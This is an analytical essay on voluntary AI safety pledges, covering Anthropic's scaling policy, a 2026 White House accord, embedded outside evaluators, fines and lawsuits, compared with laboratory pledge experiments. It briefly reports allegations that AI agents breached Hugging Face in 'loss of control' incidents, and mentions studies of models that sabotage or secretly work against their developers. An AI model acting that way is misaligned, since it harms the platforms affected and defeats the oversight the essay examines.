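*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, acknowledges that the earlier policy easily gave the impression that Anthropic had committed to pause unilaterally, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

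The new policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Players in Schmidt and Ockenfels's study likewise promised less when they had to keep their word. If the comparison holds, Anthropic's narrower promises may be more reliable than its old ones but require less of the company.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump described the approach as corporate "self-policing". The signatories agreed to four layers of oversight:

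1. Internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. A board committee that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

None of these layers limits how capable a model may become. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither establishes a common auditor nor specifies a single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

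The companies have since agreed on dates. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

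Adding dates to a pledge makes compliance easier to check, but it does not make the pledge more ambitious. A company could hire an auditor on time and still develop its models as it had planned. Most players in Del Ponte and colleagues' experiment likewise kept their pledges without cutting their output.

The planned standards could do more if the six companies agreed on a common minimum. Schmidt and Ockenfels's players gave more under a uniform minimum than under individual commitments, even without enforcement. However, the players were choosing an amount of money, which is much easier to define than a safety standard.

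### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR had begun work. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers.

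The table compares two of these arrangements, using the terms in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
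| Access | Office space, company hardware, and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees it has not approved in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |

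Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's assessors had very narrow access and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz argues that the program plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but falls short of Altman's promise. This shortfall resembles the gap between pledges and contributions in the laboratory, but it may still close because OpenAI calls this a first phase.

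Evaluators could reduce uncertainty about what companies are doing. Players in the laboratory saw one another's contributions, while AI companies hide much of their work from rivals. If evaluators publish promptly, competitors might learn sooner that a company has crossed a limit, which would make it safer for companies to hold back on the condition that others do too. But evaluators cannot remove uncertainty about where danger begins, because nobody inside the companies knows that either.

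The laboratory results on review give less reason for optimism about what happens after a bad report. Grades from other players did not significantly raise contributions, but the power to reject pledges did in one treatment. The embedded evaluators are more like the graders, because their role is to investigate and publish. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decisions about development. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

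The evaluators may also lack independence, because the companies choose them. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over publication. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but cautioned against treating its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

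### Have companies kept earlier promises?

Anthropic has kept some promises, had small lapses on others and rewritten some. When it reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and gave itself more flexibility in the new version of the policy, extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

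A more serious dispute concerns Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), increasingly strict sets of safeguards. In 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections but without the detailed ASL-4 warning signs it had promised. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original policy, and that the current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4.

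The same release is evidence that a trigger can affect behavior. Anthropic applied the stricter protections after evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. It might have done so even without a written policy, but the policy had at least prepared the company to respond. Anthropic also kept a later promise to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

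These cases show why a company's compliance is harder to judge than a player's in the laboratory. A player's pledge was a number that stayed the same until everyone had contributed, but a company can revise its policy before a promise falls due and then comply with the new version. A fair assessor would have to compare the company's conduct with both the original promise and the current one, and consider whether it had a good reason for the change.

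### Laws and penalties

Governments can impose penalties that companies cannot escape by leaving a voluntary agreement. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

Whether such a fine deters a company depends on how much it would gain by breaking the rules and how likely it is to be caught. With a 50 percent chance of the maximum fine, a company that cared only about money would still break a rule if doing so were worth more than 1.5 percent of its turnover. The lead in a race to build advanced AI could be worth more than that. In the laboratory, fines large enough to deter a selfish player worked, while smaller ones had mixed results.

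The rule a fine enforces matters as much as the fine's size. In the Singapore experiment, fines for breaking self-chosen pledges did not reduce output. If companies respond the same way, a law that only requires them to follow their own safety plans will encourage modest plans. A common legal standard avoids that problem, but lawmakers then have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

American states have started with transparency. The Decoder reports that Anthropic backed bills in California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that transparency was no longer enough. He called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block or withdraw models with unacceptable risks. A company cannot decline a mandatory audit or end it when the findings become uncomfortable, as it can with a voluntary evaluation.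 The power to block a model would come closer to the vote that raised contributions in the laboratory, because the agency could stop a company before the danger arose.

Lawsuits usually come after the harm. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over incidents that included OpenAI's agents breaching Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, but the case may make companies more careful about similar failures. The threat of a later penalty is weaker for a catastrophe so large that the company could not pay for it or no court would be left to hear the case. Companies could avoid this problem by paying a deposit in advance, which they would lose if they crossed an agreed trigger. Nobody has tested deposits with AI developers,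 however.

### The case for voluntary pledges

Voluntary pledges might work better among AI companies than among nearly 200 countries because fewer companies work at the frontier. Small groups also formed binding institutions more easily than larger ones in the laboratory, and the White House accord has six signatories. But a developer outside the accord could still cause a disaster, and the signatories cannot make up for its recklessness by being more careful themselves.

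The companies also deal with one another repeatedly, so they can make a small commitment, see whether rivals match it and then go further. Small steps seemed to help players in the laboratory. The pledges on embedded evaluators followed a similar course, with Anthropic going first and OpenAI promising to match it. So far OpenAI has come closer to matching Anthropic's promise than to matching the access Anthropic gives evaluators.

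Even a weak pledge can produce information that lawmakers later use. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, more than 16 companies had committed to follow safety plans, and Anthropic urged governments to enforce the transparency of those plans. The embedded evaluations may show what access an auditor needs and which redactions are reasonable. METR supports trying out such arrangements before they become formal oversight. The experiments do not test this benefit, because the players could not use what they learned to write a law.

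### The case against relying on them

Most players in the chip game broke their pledges when the threshold was uncertain. AI developers are also unsure where danger begins, and the chance to get ahead of rivals gives them another reason to break a pledge. Their pledges are also harder to check, since evaluators may disagree about a model's capabilities even after seeing the same test results.

A voluntary agreement might also reduce the pressure for a stronger one. Crowell & Moring note that the White House endorsed self-policing amid mounting calls for regulation. This does not show that the accord prevented a law, because a law might have failed to pass even without it.

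However, a failed agreement may do lasting damage. In Barrett and Dannenberg's trade experiment, groups that linked trade to the public good and failed to cooperate rarely recovered. If AI companies react the same way, visibly breaking a pledge could make the next agreement harder to reach.
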